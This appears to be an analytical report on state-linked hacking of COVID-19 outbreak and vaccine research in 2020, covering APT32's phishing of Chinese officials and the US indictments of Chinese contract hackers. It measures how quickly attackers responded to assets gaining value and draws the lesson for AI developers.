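# State Cyber Operations Against COVID-19 Vaccine Research in 2020, and What Their Timing Implies for AI Developers

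## What changed in early 2020, and how a change in targeting can be dated

During 2020, hackers working for several governments tried to break into laboratories, drug companies and public health bodies that were studying the new coronavirus and developing COVID-19 vaccines. Officials and security companies have publicly tied such operations to Vietnam, China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. States had spied on medical research before, but within weeks coronavirus research went from a fairly small speciality to something almost every government wanted.

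An asset-value shock is a jump like this in what an asset is worth to outsiders, in this case foreign states. Most such shocks are hard to date, but the main events of early 2020 have known dates, some to the minute, so we can ask how long state hackers took to respond. The answer matters to AI developers because their models may also jump in value to foreign states when a new generation appears.

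### What became valuable, and when

The Wuhan Municipal Health Commission posted the first public notice of the outbreak at 1:38 p.m. on 31 December 2019. It reported 27 cases of pneumonia linked to a seafood market, seven of them serious, according to the Congressional Research Service's chronology *COVID-19 and China*. Two internal notices had leaked online the previous day, each within about ten minutes of being sent to hospitals. The World Health Organization (WHO) picked up the public statement the same day it was posted, according to its own timeline (WHO, 2020).

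There was no vaccine research on the virus to steal yet. The valuable secrets were how many people were ill, what they had, and whether they were infecting each other. Wuhan doctors suspected person-to-person spread in late December, but Chinese authorities didn't publicly confirm it until 20 January. A foreign government that wanted this information during those three weeks had reason to spy on Chinese health officials, but little reason to spy on drug companies.

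The next secret was the virus's genome, the full genetic sequence from which laboratories can design tests and vaccines. Several Chinese laboratories had it before it became public. The company BGI Genomics finished a sequence on 29 December without grasping its importance, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology had one on 2 January. *A Novel Coronavirus Genome Identified in a Cluster of Pneumonia Cases* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), by scientists at China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, dates their first complete genome to 3 January.

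About a week later, the virologist Holmes (2020) posted a genome sequence on an open website, in *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*, for a consortium led by Yong-Zhen Zhang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The post is dated 10 January, but WHO's timeline lists 11 January as the day the agency received sequences from China, and most accounts use that date. Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after he released the data.

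From then on, anyone could freely obtain the genome needed to design a vaccine. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the biotechnology company Moderna had already been working on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus disease. As NIH (2020) described, they quickly chose a sequence for the spike protein on the new virus's surface and put it into Moderna's existing messenger-RNA system, which delivers genetic instructions to the body's cells. Competitors had access to the same genome, but not to Moderna's laboratory notes or its knowledge of how to make the delivery system work.

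WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January, a week after its expert committee had split evenly on whether to do so. Outside China, there were then 98 known cases in 18 countries and no deaths. After the declaration, which added little new science, no government could easily treat the outbreak as a local Chinese matter. On 11 and 12 February, WHO brought together more than 300 experts and funders from 48 countries to agree on research priorities.

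Human trials began on 16 March, when four volunteers in Seattle received Moderna's candidate. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute (2020), which ran the trial, wrote that no other human trial of a vaccine against the virus had begun by that date. That day, NIH announced the trial's size (45 volunteers), the three doses (25, 100 and 250 micrograms) and the gap between injections (about 28 days). The volunteers' immune responses and the details of production were not public.

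The large trials followed in the summer. Moderna's began on 27 July, with a plan for about 30,000 volunteers at some 89 American sites. CIDRAP's *Phase 3 trial for Moderna COVID-19 vaccine begins amid US summer surge* put the number of vaccines then in human trials at 27 worldwide. The design was again public. NIAID, the NIH institute that co-developed the vaccine, even published the level of efficacy the trial was meant to detect, 60% (*Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins*, 2020). But neither the volunteers nor the investigators knew who had received the vaccine and who had received salt water, and an independent monitoring board reviewed the unblinded results. So for some months, hackers could have stolen little from the people running the trial about the most important question, whether the vaccine worked.

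There was manufacturing know-how to steal. The US government was paying for large-scale production while the trials were still running, and Moderna's delivery system was proprietary. NIAID and Moderna were also seeking patents, but patent applications eventually become public, so a thief would have gained most from the practical production knowledge that patents tend to leave out.

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced the first efficacy results on 9 November, and Moderna followed on 16 November. The headline numbers were now public, but the full files that companies submit to medicines regulators, which include manufacturing and quality-control data, were still confidential. Both the companies and the regulators now held copies. Over eleven months, the places worth breaking into had expanded from health offices in China to research laboratories, manufacturers and government agencies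 in many countries.

### Measuring the delay

Here, targeting means any deliberate hostile step against a chosen organisation, whether or not it succeeds. It includes phishing (sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or install malicious software) and scanning a laboratory's servers for weaknesses. Compromise is targeting that gives the attacker access to an account or system. The onset lag is the time between an asset's new value becoming visible and the first known hostile step against it. The disclosure lag is the time between a hostile step and its first public report.

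A Canadian case shows how these work. In mid-April 2020 a foreign attacker compromised a Canadian biopharmaceutical company, almost certainly to steal its intellectual property, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Impact of COVID-19 on cyber threats to the health sector* (2020). The Centre, Canada's national authority on the subject, named neither the company nor a country. Taking "mid-April" as the 15th, the delay depends heavily on the event from which one counts:

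| Starting event | Date | Days until 15 April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of the Wuhan cluster | 31 December 2019 | 106 |
| Publication of the genome | 11 January 2020 | 95 |
| WHO emergency declaration | 30 January 2020 | 76 |
| First human vaccine trial | 16 March 2020 | 30 |
| Moderna's large trial | 27 July 2020 | None (the attack came first) |

The same intrusion can look like a response within one month or after three and a half months, depending on the starting date. The right date depends on what the attacker wanted, which outsiders usually have to guess. For news of the outbreak, the natural start is 31 December. For vaccine designs, 11 January is about the earliest sensible start, because design work could hardly begin without the genome. For results from human trials, the start is 16 March at the earliest. Counting every attack from 31 December makes the thieves of trial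 data look slow, even though there was no trial data to steal until spring.

Chinese government scientists had the genome at least a week before its publication, so Chinese agencies could in principle have foreseen the value of vaccine research sooner than anyone else. Counting from the public dates may therefore understate how long China took to change its targeting.

The definition of onset lag counts only known attacks, so if an earlier attack went unnoticed, the true lag was shorter than the measured one. For a given starting date, the measured lag is therefore an upper limit, provided that the attack was a response to the new value.

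The Canadian bulletin also shows the delay between an intrusion and its disclosure. The Centre wrote it from information available up to 1 June, so if it was the first public mention of the intrusion, disclosure took at least six and a half weeks. Other delays were shorter. Emails that posed as messages from WHO's director-general and carried keystroke-recording software began on 19 March and appeared in a British-American warning 20 days later.

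### The official warnings of 2020

Government warnings are the easiest part of this history to date, which makes it tempting to use them as the dates of attacks. Many of them contain the label APT, for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a tracked hacking group, usually one thought to serve a state. The main warnings, in order, were these:

- 19 and 20 March: The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned medical researchers, in a notice that reached staff as McGill University's *Cyber Threats to the Canadian Medical Research Community during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). The next day's alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threats to Canadian health organizations* (2020), covered the wider health sector.
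- 26 March: The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a paper on attacks on healthcare through flaws in Citrix and Zoho software. HHS attributed them to APT41, which it lists among Chinese groups.
- 8 April: The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued a joint warning about hackers exploiting the pandemic.
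- 5 May: CISA and the NCSC issued another, on the targeting of healthcare and medical research.
- 13 May: The FBI and CISA accused China of targeting COVID-19 research organisations.
- June: The Canadian Centre published the bulletin with the mid-April intrusion, and HHS briefed the American health sector on hacking groups.
- 16 July: The NCSC and its allies accused APT29, a group they placed within Russian intelligence, of attacking vaccine developers, as reported in Silicon UK's *Coronavirus*.
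- 28 October: CISA, the FBI and HHS issued a joint alert about ransomware (software that locks a victim's files for payment) in hospitals, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2020) passed on two days later.
- 19 November: HHS issued a brief on Chinese state-sponsored activity.

A warning can come before the first known attack as well as after it, so warnings should not be equated with attacks. In the Canadian alerts of March, the Centre wrote that sophisticated attackers "may attempt" to steal research towards a vaccine. This was a forecast, made almost four weeks before the only intrusion into a Canadian company that the Centre later described.

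The two joint British-American warnings named no state, and they differ more than their similar wording suggests. The 8 April warning, CISA's *COVID-19 Exploited by Malicious Cyber Actors*, is mostly about the use of the virus as bait. Criminals and state groups were sending emails with subject lines such as "Coronavirus Updates", building fake login pages, and offering a phone app that claimed to track the outbreak but locked the phone for ransom. CISA and the NCSC wrote that the state groups' goals and targets remained consistent with long-standing priorities such as espionage. The warning is evidence of new lures, but a coronavirus-themed email sent to a defence ministry is not evidence of whether the sender wanted vaccine research.

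The 5 May warning, CISA's *APT Groups Target Healthcare and Essential Services*, lists the targets as healthcare bodies, drug companies, universities, medical research organisations and local governments. The two agencies said they were investigating a number of incidents, and that the attackers wanted information for their own countries' research into COVID-19 medicine.

The agencies said attackers scanned companies' public websites for unpatched software flaws, including a known one in Citrix products and others in the virtual private networks that staff use to connect from home. They also described large password-spraying campaigns, in which an attacker tries one common password against many accounts before trying another password. This avoids the lockouts that repeated failures on a single account would trigger. In earlier cases, attackers who got into one mailbox had downloaded the organisation's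 whole address list and sprayed those accounts too.

CISA and the NCSC did not name the victims, say how many incidents there had been or date the first one. Their warning therefore shows only that such targeting was under way by 5 May. Dating the onset to that day would give a lag of 126 days from the Wuhan notice, which is too long, because the Canadian company had been compromised about three weeks before 5 May.

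Another difficulty is that laboratories became easier to attack just as they became more valuable. Reports of attackers exploiting the Citrix flaw had circulated since early January, and in March organisations everywhere rushed to set up remote access. Some of the scanning that reached medical researchers may have been part of a general sweep for weak systems. The best official evidence that demand for intelligence had also changed is the Canadian Centre's judgement that governments were "almost certainly" giving their intelligence agencies new collection requirements on COVID-19. The Centre drew partly on classified reporting, so outsiders cannot check the judgement, but it is plausible.

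### Medical research was already a target

Attackers were already targeting medical research before the pandemic. In August 2019 the American security company FireEye published a report on threats to healthcare. One of its cases, described by TechNode (2019), was an attack that April on an American health centre specialising in cancer. HHS's *APT and Cybercriminal Targeting of HCS* (2020) lists a Chinese group, APT22, that had targeted a cancer research centre, possibly the same one, over several years. FireEye also found attackers stealing intellectual property from drug companies, hospitals and universities, according to Dark Reading's *State-Sponsored Cyberattacks Target Medical Research*.

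Groups from outside China had also targeted healthcare, according to FireEye. Its list, as SecurityWeek reported it, included the Russian group APT29 and the Vietnamese group APT32, both of which appear again in 2020.

An attack on a drug company in spring 2020 is therefore weak evidence that the attacker was responding to the pandemic, since it might well have happened anyway. The evidence is stronger when the victim had only recently become of interest to spies, or when the attacker specifically sought coronavirus files, but public reports seldom give that much detail. A group that already had working passwords at a vaccine company in December 2019 could also have started reading its coronavirus files in January without sending any phishing emails, and investigators would have found no new attack whose start they could date.

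## Vietnam-linked phishing of Wuhan officials, January 2020

The earliest reported case raises the same difficulty, because the suspected attackers had been spying on Chinese institutions for years before the outbreak. The main evidence comes from *Vietnamese Threat Actors APT32 Targeting Wuhan Government* (Henderson, Roncone et al., 2020), by analysts at Mandiant, then part of FireEye. They reported that APT32, also known as OceanLotus, had emailed China's Ministry of Emergency Management on 6 January, six days after the first public notice of the Wuhan cluster. They also found that the group had targeted accounts in Wuhan's city government. They believed that its aim throughout the campaign, which ran until at least April, was to collect intelligence on the COVID-19 crisis.

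If they were right about the first email, a state had its hackers seeking information about the outbreak within a week. But the only evidence that it acted so quickly is that email, which was about office equipment.

### How the emails worked

The 6 January email came from a Chinese webmail address, and its subject line referred to the results of bids to supply office equipment. It contained a tracking link that included the recipient's email address, making it unique to that person. When a recipient opens such a message, the mail program requests a file from the link's address, and the sender's server records the request. The other tracking links Mandiant found had endings typical of image files, which many mail programs load without a click. Marketing companies use the same method to track who reads their newsletters.

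A successful request shows the sender that the account is in use and when someone read the message. It usually also reveals the reader's IP address and some details of their software. It doesn't reveal passwords or documents, so even if the 6 January email worked, the hackers couldn't have learned from it how many people in Wuhan were ill. It could only have helped them choose whom to attack next.

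FireEye said the hackers had sent tracking emails to a small group of people and planned to follow them with malicious attachments (Stubbs and Satter, *Vietnam-linked hackers targeted Chinese government over coronavirus response*, 2020). The attachments would install METALJACK, a program that gives an outsider access to the victim's computer.

Mandiant had a copy of the loader, a small program that starts METALJACK, but had not worked out the full sequence that launched the loader. The loader first opened a harmless document, a Chinese-language copy of a *New York Times* article about China tracking travellers from Hubei, the province around Wuhan. While the victim looked at this decoy, the loader collected the computer's name and username, added them to a web address and tried to contact a server there. If this succeeded, it loaded METALJACK into memory. METALJACK then connected to a separate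 command-and-control server, from which the attackers could send it instructions.

Access to a Wuhan official's computer could have exposed unpublished case counts, internal orders and plans for travel restrictions, but the public record shows only targeting, with no confirmed compromise. Bloomberg's *Vietnamese Hackers Targeted China Officials at Heart of Outbreak* reports that Ben Read, a FireEye manager who co-wrote the report, said the company didn't know whether the hackers had succeeded. Cyber Law Toolkit's *APT32 attacks on Chinese government (2020)*, an entry in a collection of cases for lawyers, lists confidential government data as possibly compromised, but its source for this is the article by Stubbs and Satter, which reported only attempts with an unclear outcome.

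### The link to Vietnam, and the denial

FireEye tied the emails to APT32 through METALJACK, which it said only that group used. The link from APT32 to the Vietnamese state is less direct and depends mostly on who the victims were. According to NDTV, FireEye director Nick Carr said in 2017 that everything his company had seen the group do was "of interest to the nation of Vietnam". The group's targets included foreign companies doing business in Vietnam. In several cases the hackers wanted to know how those companies were complying with local regulations, which Carr had rarely seen other groups look for.

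Carl Thayer, an Australian scholar of Vietnam, listed other victims of the group in The Diplomat's *Did Vietnamese Hackers Target the Chinese Government to Get Information on COVID-19* (2020), including carmakers, human rights groups and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It is hard to think of another state that would want to target all of them. But Thayer couldn't say which part of the Vietnamese government ran the group. He considered the Ministry of Public Security, the cyber command that the defence ministry set up in 2017, the communications ministry, and a separate body reporting to the country's top leaders. There is also no public record of an order to collect information on the virus.

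Vietnam rejected the accusation the day after FireEye published it. In the Foreign Ministry's *Remarks by the Deputy Spokesperson of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2020), Ngo Toan Thang called it "groundless information" and said that Vietnam strictly bans all cyberattacks. Bloomberg Law's *Vietnam Denies Government-Tied Hackers Target Auto Industry* (2019) reports that the ministry gave nearly the same answer in March 2019, when FireEye accused APT32 of attacking foreign car companies. The ministry had also given a similar answer in 2017. A government would probably deny the accusation whether or not the hackers worked for it, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

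The Chinese government could have confirmed or denied that the emails arrived, but when a reporter asked on 24 April, foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang did not comment directly on whether hackers had attacked Chinese officials in this case, Daly and Lee of Reuters reported. He said the whole world should condemn cyberattacks on institutions fighting the pandemic. He also described China as a victim of cyberattacks and offered to work with other countries against them, according to CGTN's *China condemns cyber attacks on anti-pandemic institutions* (2020).

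### A response to the outbreak, or routine spying?

The sceptical reading starts from APT32's history of attacking China. The Chinese security company QiAnXin (2019) traced the group's attacks back to April 2012. It said the group first targeted Chinese maritime agencies, research institutes and shipping companies, and later almost every important organisation. Thayer told Bloomberg that China was Vietnam's largest target for intelligence collection. A researcher at the Slovak security company ESET said APT32 had also used METALJACK in the preceding months against other governments and businesses in East Asia.

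An email from APT32 to a Chinese ministry was therefore not unusual. If the group was emailing Chinese ministries every week or two, say, one of its emails would probably have fallen in the week after the Wuhan notice by chance. Mandiant didn't publish how often APT32 had targeted the Ministry of Emergency Management in 2019, which would be the best evidence of whether the timing was a coincidence.

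The ministry was also an odd first target for a hacker seeking case numbers in the first week of January. The team investigating the Wuhan cases came from the National Health Commission and China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Tan and colleagues, and none of the official addresses in Mandiant's published list belonged to either body. The list may well be incomplete, and an emergency ministry would see plans for quarantines and transport, but health officials would have been a better source of case numbers.

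The office-equipment subject line is weaker evidence of the sender's aims than it looks, and no better than a coronavirus lure would be. Someone who wants an official to open an email has good reason to choose a dull topic, and an unexpected message about a mysterious pneumonia might have aroused suspicion.

The infrastructure is ambiguous too. One of the two domains in the tracking links had served in December as a command-and-control server for a METALJACK campaign, probably against Southeast Asian countries, so APT32 clearly didn't register it in response to the outbreak. But having servers already running would also have made a quick response easy, since the hackers needed only a new email and addresses to send it to.

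A foreign government took an interest in the outbreak within six days. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention first posted a travel notice about it on 6 January, the day of the email; a later version, CDC (2020), gives the same date. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Reuters that the hacking suggested Vietnam had acted quickly online as well as at its border. He said the earliest attempt FireEye identified came a week before the first known infection outside China.

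The choice of Wuhan is the best evidence that the phishing was a response to the outbreak. The city is far inland, and Vietnam's main quarrel with China is over the South China Sea. The outbreak explains the targeting much better than any ordinary reason a Vietnamese intelligence service might have had to spy on Wuhan's officials. The same two domains appear in the tracking links for Wuhan accounts and ministry accounts, so one team was probably behind both.

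Mandiant published no dates for the Wuhan links. The 6 January date applies only to the email to the ministry, which has the weaker connection to the virus. The Wuhan emails may have been sent the same day or in March. News reports tended to merge the two findings, implying that hackers targeted Wuhan officials in the first week of January. That may be true, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

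The decoy article came later than the first email, since China began tracking travellers from Hubei only after the outbreak had spread. It shows that APT32 used the virus as bait, and the loader contacted one of the domains in the Wuhan tracking links. *全球高级持续性威胁（APT）2020年中报告* (2020), QiAnXin's review of hacking groups worldwide in the first half of the year, reports that foreign groups used the virus against Chinese targets from late January. APT32 accounted for 29% of the virus-themed activity by such groups, the largest share.

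That figure is hard to interpret because a Chinese company can be expected to see more of the groups that attack China, and because QiAnXin published percentages without totals. Several of the shares are multiples of 3.5%, which would fit a total of only about 28 cases. QiAnXin also found APT32 using bird flu as a lure, so the group seems to have picked whatever disease was in the news. QiAnXin's findings still provide support from outside FireEye, though they don't cover the 6 January email.

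Read argued instead that the outbreak must have been a priority because Vietnam had assigned its one main hacking group to it. "This group is what Vietnam has for cyber-espionage," he told Bloomberg, adding that the country didn't have four or five times that capacity. This is unpersuasive because APT32 continued its other work. Amnesty International found that the group sent spyware in April 2020 to VOICE, an organisation in the Philippines that supports Vietnamese refugees. A few tracking emails also take little effort, so they are weak evidence of how much work Vietnam shifted to the outbreak.

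APT32 probably did collect information on the outbreak between January and April, but it is much less certain that it had started by 6 January. A team that was already emailing Chinese ministries could also have been asked to find out about the outbreak while keeping mostly the same methods and targets, in which case the email was partly routine and partly a response. The evidence therefore allows a delay of between six days, from the Wuhan notice to 6 January, and 113 days, from the notice to FireEye's publication on 22 April.

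The first email was disclosed 107 days after it was sent. This delay can be hard to see in public databases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Wuhan government and China's Ministry of Emergency Management* (2020), an entry in the think tank's tracker of state cyber operations, lists the case under April, the month of the report.

### Why news of the outbreak came before vaccine secrets

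The genome was still unpublished on 6 January, so there was almost no vaccine work to steal. Vietnam needed to know how fast the disease was really spreading so it could decide whether to close a long land border, stop flights and quarantine travellers. Those measures would be much less useful if they came two weeks late. A government can act on an accurate case count the same day, while vaccine designs stay useful for longer, but only to a country with the laboratories and factories to use them.

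Vietnam also had reason to doubt what China told it. It was one of the first countries that SARS reached in 2003, and The Diplomat's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities and Public Health Intelligence* (2020) suggested that officials in Hanoi may have assumed from the start that China would hide the scale of the outbreak. In an account he called speculative, Thayer imagined that Vietnamese diplomats first asked their Chinese counterparts and learned little, and that Vietnam's leaders then told their intelligence agencies to use every available source, including informants, friendly foreign services and Chinese social media. Hacking would have been one source among many, and it would have required little effort, since APT32's methods were fairly rudimentary and didn't use up any valuable software flaws.

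Vietnam acted early. By the end of January it had reported one of the first cases of human-to-human transmission outside China, and its national airline had suspended all flights to China. In February the government locked down a village of 10,000 people. By late April Vietnam had fewer than 300 confirmed cases and no reported deaths. There is no evidence that the hackers obtained anything useful, and testing and lockdowns were standard practice across much of Asia, so Vietnam's early response and low case count do not show that the hacking helped.

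QiAnXin reported in its review that APT32 sent its virus and bird-flu lures to research laboratories as well as government offices. The company didn't specify when, or what the hackers wanted from the laboratories. In early 2020, laboratories held test results and virus samples, from which a worried neighbouring government could have learned a good deal about the outbreak itself.

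## Chinese contract hackers and American research, January to May 2020

Mandiant published a date for only one of the emails it attributed to APT32, but American prosecutors have been much more exact about when Chinese hackers acted. In two indictments, they accused four men of hacking with or for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), the country's main civilian intelligence service. They listed days on which two of them allegedly probed or broke into organisations studying the virus.

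These are allegations. An American grand jury hears mostly from the prosecution and needs much less proof to approve charges than a trial jury needs to convict. Neither case had gone to trial by the end of April 2026.

### Three biotech firms in eight days

Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi were former classmates who had studied computing in Chengdu, China. In July 2020 a grand jury in Washington State charged them with a hacking campaign that had lasted more than ten years and hit hundreds of victims. Justice Department officials called it one of the most prolific the FBI had ever tracked, according to *Two college friends-turned-prolific hackers allegedly tried to steal COVID vaccine data* (Gallagher and Riley, 2020).

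The dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), which gives each one as "on or about" a particular day. Prosecutors listed several dozen acts that they said furthered the conspiracy, four of them involving companies working on the coronavirus. They attributed all four to Li, who they said did most of the break-ins while Dong looked for victims and ways into their networks.

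| Date in 2020 | Company | What it had made public | Days since its announcement | What Li allegedly did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 27 January | Maryland biotech firm | Research on a possible vaccine | Less than a week | Searched for vulnerabilities |
| 27 January | Massachusetts biotech firm | Research on a possible vaccine | Not given | Reconnaissance on its network |
| 1 February | California biotech firm | Research on antiviral drugs | One | Searched for vulnerabilities |
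| 12 May | California diagnostics company | Work on testing kits | Not given | Searched for vulnerabilities |

On 25 January the genome had been public for two weeks, and WHO had not yet declared an emergency. Prosecutors said the two men found victims partly by reading business news websites. This may explain their speed, since announcing a vaccine project could bring a company to their attention.

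Prosecutors didn't name any of the four companies. Moderna, which is based in Massachusetts, confirmed to Reuters that it had been in contact with the FBI and knew of suspected "information reconnaissance activities" by the hackers (Claims Journal, 2020). Moderna announced its vaccine candidate in January. It seems almost certain that it did so after the genome came out on 11 January, in which case Li's reconnaissance followed the announcement by at most 16 days.

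The identities of the Maryland and California biotech firms are less certain. A Reuters report carried by Focus Malaysia (2020) suggested Novavax and Gilead Sciences as possible matches. Gilead declined to comment on security matters. Novavax said only that its security team had been alerted to the alleged threats in the news.

### How close the hackers got

Prosecutors used "reconnaissance" broadly in the U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 indictment. They applied it to Dong looking up a Virginia defence contractor on a consulting firm's website, and to Li scanning a Maryland manufacturer's internet addresses, browsing its subdomains and trying to reach its network administrators' tools. The reconnaissance of the Massachusetts firm was probably closer to Li's scanning, since prosecutors specified the firm's computer network. Searching for vulnerabilities is more hostile than reading about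 a company, but it doesn't give the hacker access to anything.

Prosecutors did not allege that Li broke into any of the four companies or took anything from them. The indictment lists 25 victims whose networks the pair allegedly compromised, and none of the four is among them. The charge of conspiring to steal trade secrets concerns eight other companies. In this report's terms, the four companies were targets with no known compromise.

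Some public statements blurred this. John Demers, the Justice Department's head of national security, told reporters that China sheltered such hackers to feed its "insatiable hunger" for intellectual property, "including COVID-19 research" (Demers, in *Assistant Attorney General John C. Demers Remarks for Press Conference*). Lawfare summarised the indictment as alleging that the pair had "hacked" entities fighting the pandemic. DW's *US charges Chinese hackers with targeting COVID-19 research* was more careful, noting that the indictment did not indicate whether the pair had obtained any COVID-19 research.

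The absence of a theft by July 2020 isn't very reassuring, though, because the pair were often slow to move from looking to stealing. Li allegedly scanned the Maryland manufacturer on 16 January 2015 and moved its files to China on 25 April, 99 days later. About nine months passed between the first reconnaissance of the Virginia contractor and the period of the theft. The grand jury returned its indictment on 7 July 2020, a little over five months after the first coronavirus probes. Li may have tried and failed, lost interest, or still been working on it.

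The pair usually got in through publicly known flaws in common software, sometimes so soon after a flaw was announced that many users hadn't yet installed the fix. A biotech firm that patched its servers quickly would have closed off this route. Once inside, the pair stole passwords and planted web shells, small programs that let an outsider run commands on a server. They compressed the data they wanted into files that they often disguised as images and hid in the recycle bin.

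### Profit, orders and guesswork

The probes are evidence that a hacker with ties to Chinese intelligence was interested in coronavirus research by 25 January, but they don't show whether Chinese intelligence had asked him to pursue it. Prosecutors wrote in the 2020 indictment that Li and Dong "worked with, were assisted by, and operated with the acquiescence of" the MSS, which is a looser relationship than employment.

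The two hackers cooperated with the MSS to some extent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. When Li couldn't break into the mail server of a Burmese human rights group, an MSS officer in Guangdong province gave him malware that exploited a browser flaw unknown to the software's maker. The pair allegedly gave the ministry military technology and the email passwords of Chinese dissidents. But they also sold stolen data for their own profit. In 2017 Li allegedly demanded $15,000 in cryptocurrency from a software company and threatened to publish its source code if it didn't pay.

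Prosecutors didn't identify an MSS request or a private buyer behind the coronavirus probes, though either is plausible. In early 2019 the pair allegedly stole about 107 gigabytes of drug structures and test results belonging to two American pharmaceutical companies, and prosecutors stressed how useful these would be to a commercial competitor. A vaccine design could also have been sold to a competitor.

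Li may also have acted on a guess. Prosecutors gave examples of the pair reacting quickly to what they thought the government wanted, including an attack on a Chengdu pastor a few days after the provincial government banned his church. A freelancer who anticipates what the state wants doesn't have to wait for a formal request, so he might act faster than the intelligence service itself. I think a guess is the most natural explanation for a probe that came one day after a press announcement, but the public evidence doesn't rule out an order.

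China rejected the accusation that hackers linked to it had targeted Moderna, Claims Journal reported on 31 July.

It is also possible that Li wasn't responding to the virus at all, since someone who probes many companies will sometimes hit one that has just been in the news. Prosecutors alleged that he was inside the network of an Australian solar company on 28 January, the day after the Massachusetts reconnaissance. They also alleged that he went through files from a Spanish defence firm in March and used a web shell on 1 April at a British company working on artificial intelligence and cancer research. On 13 June alone, he allegedly looked into six targets, including a space company, a cancer biotech and a messaging app popular with Hong Kong protesters.

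Prosecutors also chose which acts to list, and in July 2020 they had strong reason to choose the coronavirus ones. The four probes therefore don't show what share of his time Li spent on coronavirus targets. But probably few companies had announced coronavirus projects within three weeks of the genome's publication, and Li allegedly probed three of them in eight days, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

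The dates are this exact because investigators could apparently follow Li's activity. Companies seldom notice a scan of their servers and can rarely identify who ran it. The investigation began with a break-in at Hanford, a Department of Energy site in Washington State, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. By 2020, the evidence extended to within a month of the indictment. Demers said that private security companies had not been tracking the pair as an organised threat. Without the FBI's case, these probes would probably not be publicly known, and other hackers may have carried out similar ones in the same weeks that nobody recorded.

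### The mailboxes at a Texas university

The second case involves a successful theft, if the charges are true. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) identifies Xu Zewei as a general manager at Shanghai Powerock Network, a technology company. Prosecutors allege that he carried out assignments from the Shanghai State Security Bureau, the MSS's arm in the city, and supervised hacking by other Powerock staff. That would make him a contract hacker in the full sense, an employee of a private company who hacks at the direction of an intelligence service. The grand jury also charged a second Chinese man, Zhang Yu.

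The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker* alleges that on 19 February 2020 Xu confirmed to a bureau officer that he had compromised the network of a research university in southern Texas. On 22 February the officer allegedly told him to access specific mailboxes belonging to virologists and immunologists researching COVID-19 there. Xu allegedly confirmed later that he had the contents. The department did not date this last message or name the university.

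It also has not described what was in the emails. The first human trial of a vaccine was still more than three weeks away, so Xu can't have found trial results. Scientists' mailboxes in February 2020 more likely held early laboratory data, draft papers, grant applications and correspondence with colleagues elsewhere. Some of that would have been public within months, but getting it early might still have helped a government trying to learn which approaches looked promising.

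Li allegedly targeted companies that had just made announcements. No comparable event is known for the Texas university, so its case cannot be used to measure the delay between an announcement and an attack. However, the case does include a date on which an intelligence officer allegedly asked for coronavirus research. For every other operation described so far, outsiders have had to infer what the state wanted from what its hackers did.

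### Access before the order

Xu was already inside the network when the officer told him whose mail to open, which helps to explain how a state could respond quickly. An intelligence service starting from nothing has to choose an institution, find a weakness and break in before it can read anyone's email. The bureau had chosen which people to target within three days of Xu reporting that he had access.

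One explanation is stored access, meaning passwords or footholds that hackers gather in advance and use once the victim becomes interesting. The Justice Department's description of the Chinese contractor system fits this. It called Powerock one of many "enabling" companies that hack for the government while hiding the government's role. It said these companies break into vulnerable computers widely and only then look for information they can sell to the state, directly or through others. They sell what the state doesn't want elsewhere. If enough companies work this way, there is a fair chance that when an institution suddenly becomes important, one of them already has access to it.

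The same facts also fit another account, in which the bureau asked for coronavirus research in general terms at the start of February, Xu broke into the university to get it, and the order of 22 February narrowed the search. Prosecutors seem to favor this account, since they allege that bureau officers directed the hacking and that the conspirators set out to target universities doing COVID-19 research. They also date the conspiracy from February 2020, and would probably have chosen an earlier date if they could have shown that Xu was in the network in 2019.

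So Xu had access before the specific order, though perhaps by only a few days, and a more general order may have come before both. The public documents don't show when he first got in.

Li's alleged record is better evidence that old access can stay useful. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, on 10 March 2020 he used stolen credentials to log in to the webmail of an engineering company, almost two years after he first broke into its systems. But when he returned to a medical device company on 11 May, the web shell he had used there in February 2019 was gone. In August 2019 he had also failed to get back into the Maryland manufacturer and the Virginia contractor, both of which he had stolen from several years before.

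As far as the indictment shows, none of those companies was working on the virus, but one earlier victim might have been. In October 2018 Li allegedly planted two web shells at a US government biomedical research agency in Maryland. NIH, Moderna's partner, fits that description, but prosecutors didn't name the agency or allege that Li went back to it in 2020.

### The Exchange Server campaign and the case against Xu

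Prosecutors allege that Xu kept working for the bureau after the Texas intrusion and that, from late 2020, he and others exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, a widely used email system. This was part of a campaign that Microsoft disclosed in March 2021 and attributed to a group it called HAFNIUM. Security Boulevard's *Chinese Hacker Linked to Silk Typhoon Charged With Stealing COVID Data* (2025) uses the group's other name, Silk Typhoon. The FBI says the whole campaign targeted more than 60,000 American organisations and compromised more than 12,700. Xu's share of those is not public.

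The alleged victims included a second Texas university and an international law firm, where the hackers searched mailboxes for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS". Access again came first. Xu told Zhang on 30 January 2021 that he had compromised the university, and reported his successes to a bureau officer on 28 February. The officer then told him to get a list of other successful intrusions from a second officer.

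The case has moved slowly. A grand jury in Houston returned the indictment under seal in November 2023. Italian police arrested Xu at Milan's Malpensa airport on 3 July 2025, as he got off a plane from China (U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese state-sponsored hacker arrested on U.S. warrant*). Prosecutors unsealed the indictment five days later, more than five years and four months after the alleged message of 19 February 2020.

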